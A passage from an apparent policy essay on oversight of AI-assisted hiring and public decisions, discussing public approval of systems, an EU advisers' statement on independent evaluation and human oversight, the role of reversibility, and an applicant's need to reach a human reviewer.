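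Public approval could become a formality, just as human sign-off has, and the evidence would be out of date once the agency replaced its summariser. Green designed the proposal for governments. A private employer has no electorate, so the nearest equivalent might be a regulator or the employer's own staff. The EU supervisor recommends giving workers' representatives and affected communities a say in the design and use of such systems, including in hiring. Approval would cover the system as a whole, so an applicant whose case it handled badly would still need a person who could reconsider her case.

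The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published on 16 November 2026, is a joint statement by two groups that advise the Commission, one of chief scientific advisers and one of ethics experts. The advisers argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough, and that Europe needs to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. They think lower-risk uses may advance more quickly, but uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards. According to DG Humana, they also call for "meaningful human oversight" and the protection of human agency.

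Their emphasis on reversibility could help determine how much AI assistance is acceptable. If the employer can still interview a wrongly rejected applicant next week, a quick AI-assisted review followed by proper reconsideration on request may protect her fairly well. Once somebody else has the job, the employer can no longer easily correct the mistake, so the first review has to be much better.

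DG Humana asks whose agency such statements are meant to protect, since the operator, the overseer and the person affected may have different interests. A better dashboard gives Ana more control over the scoring model, but it doesn't give the applicant a way to tell Ana about the certificate. To do that, the applicant needs to know what the summary included about her and to reach someone who will open the file.
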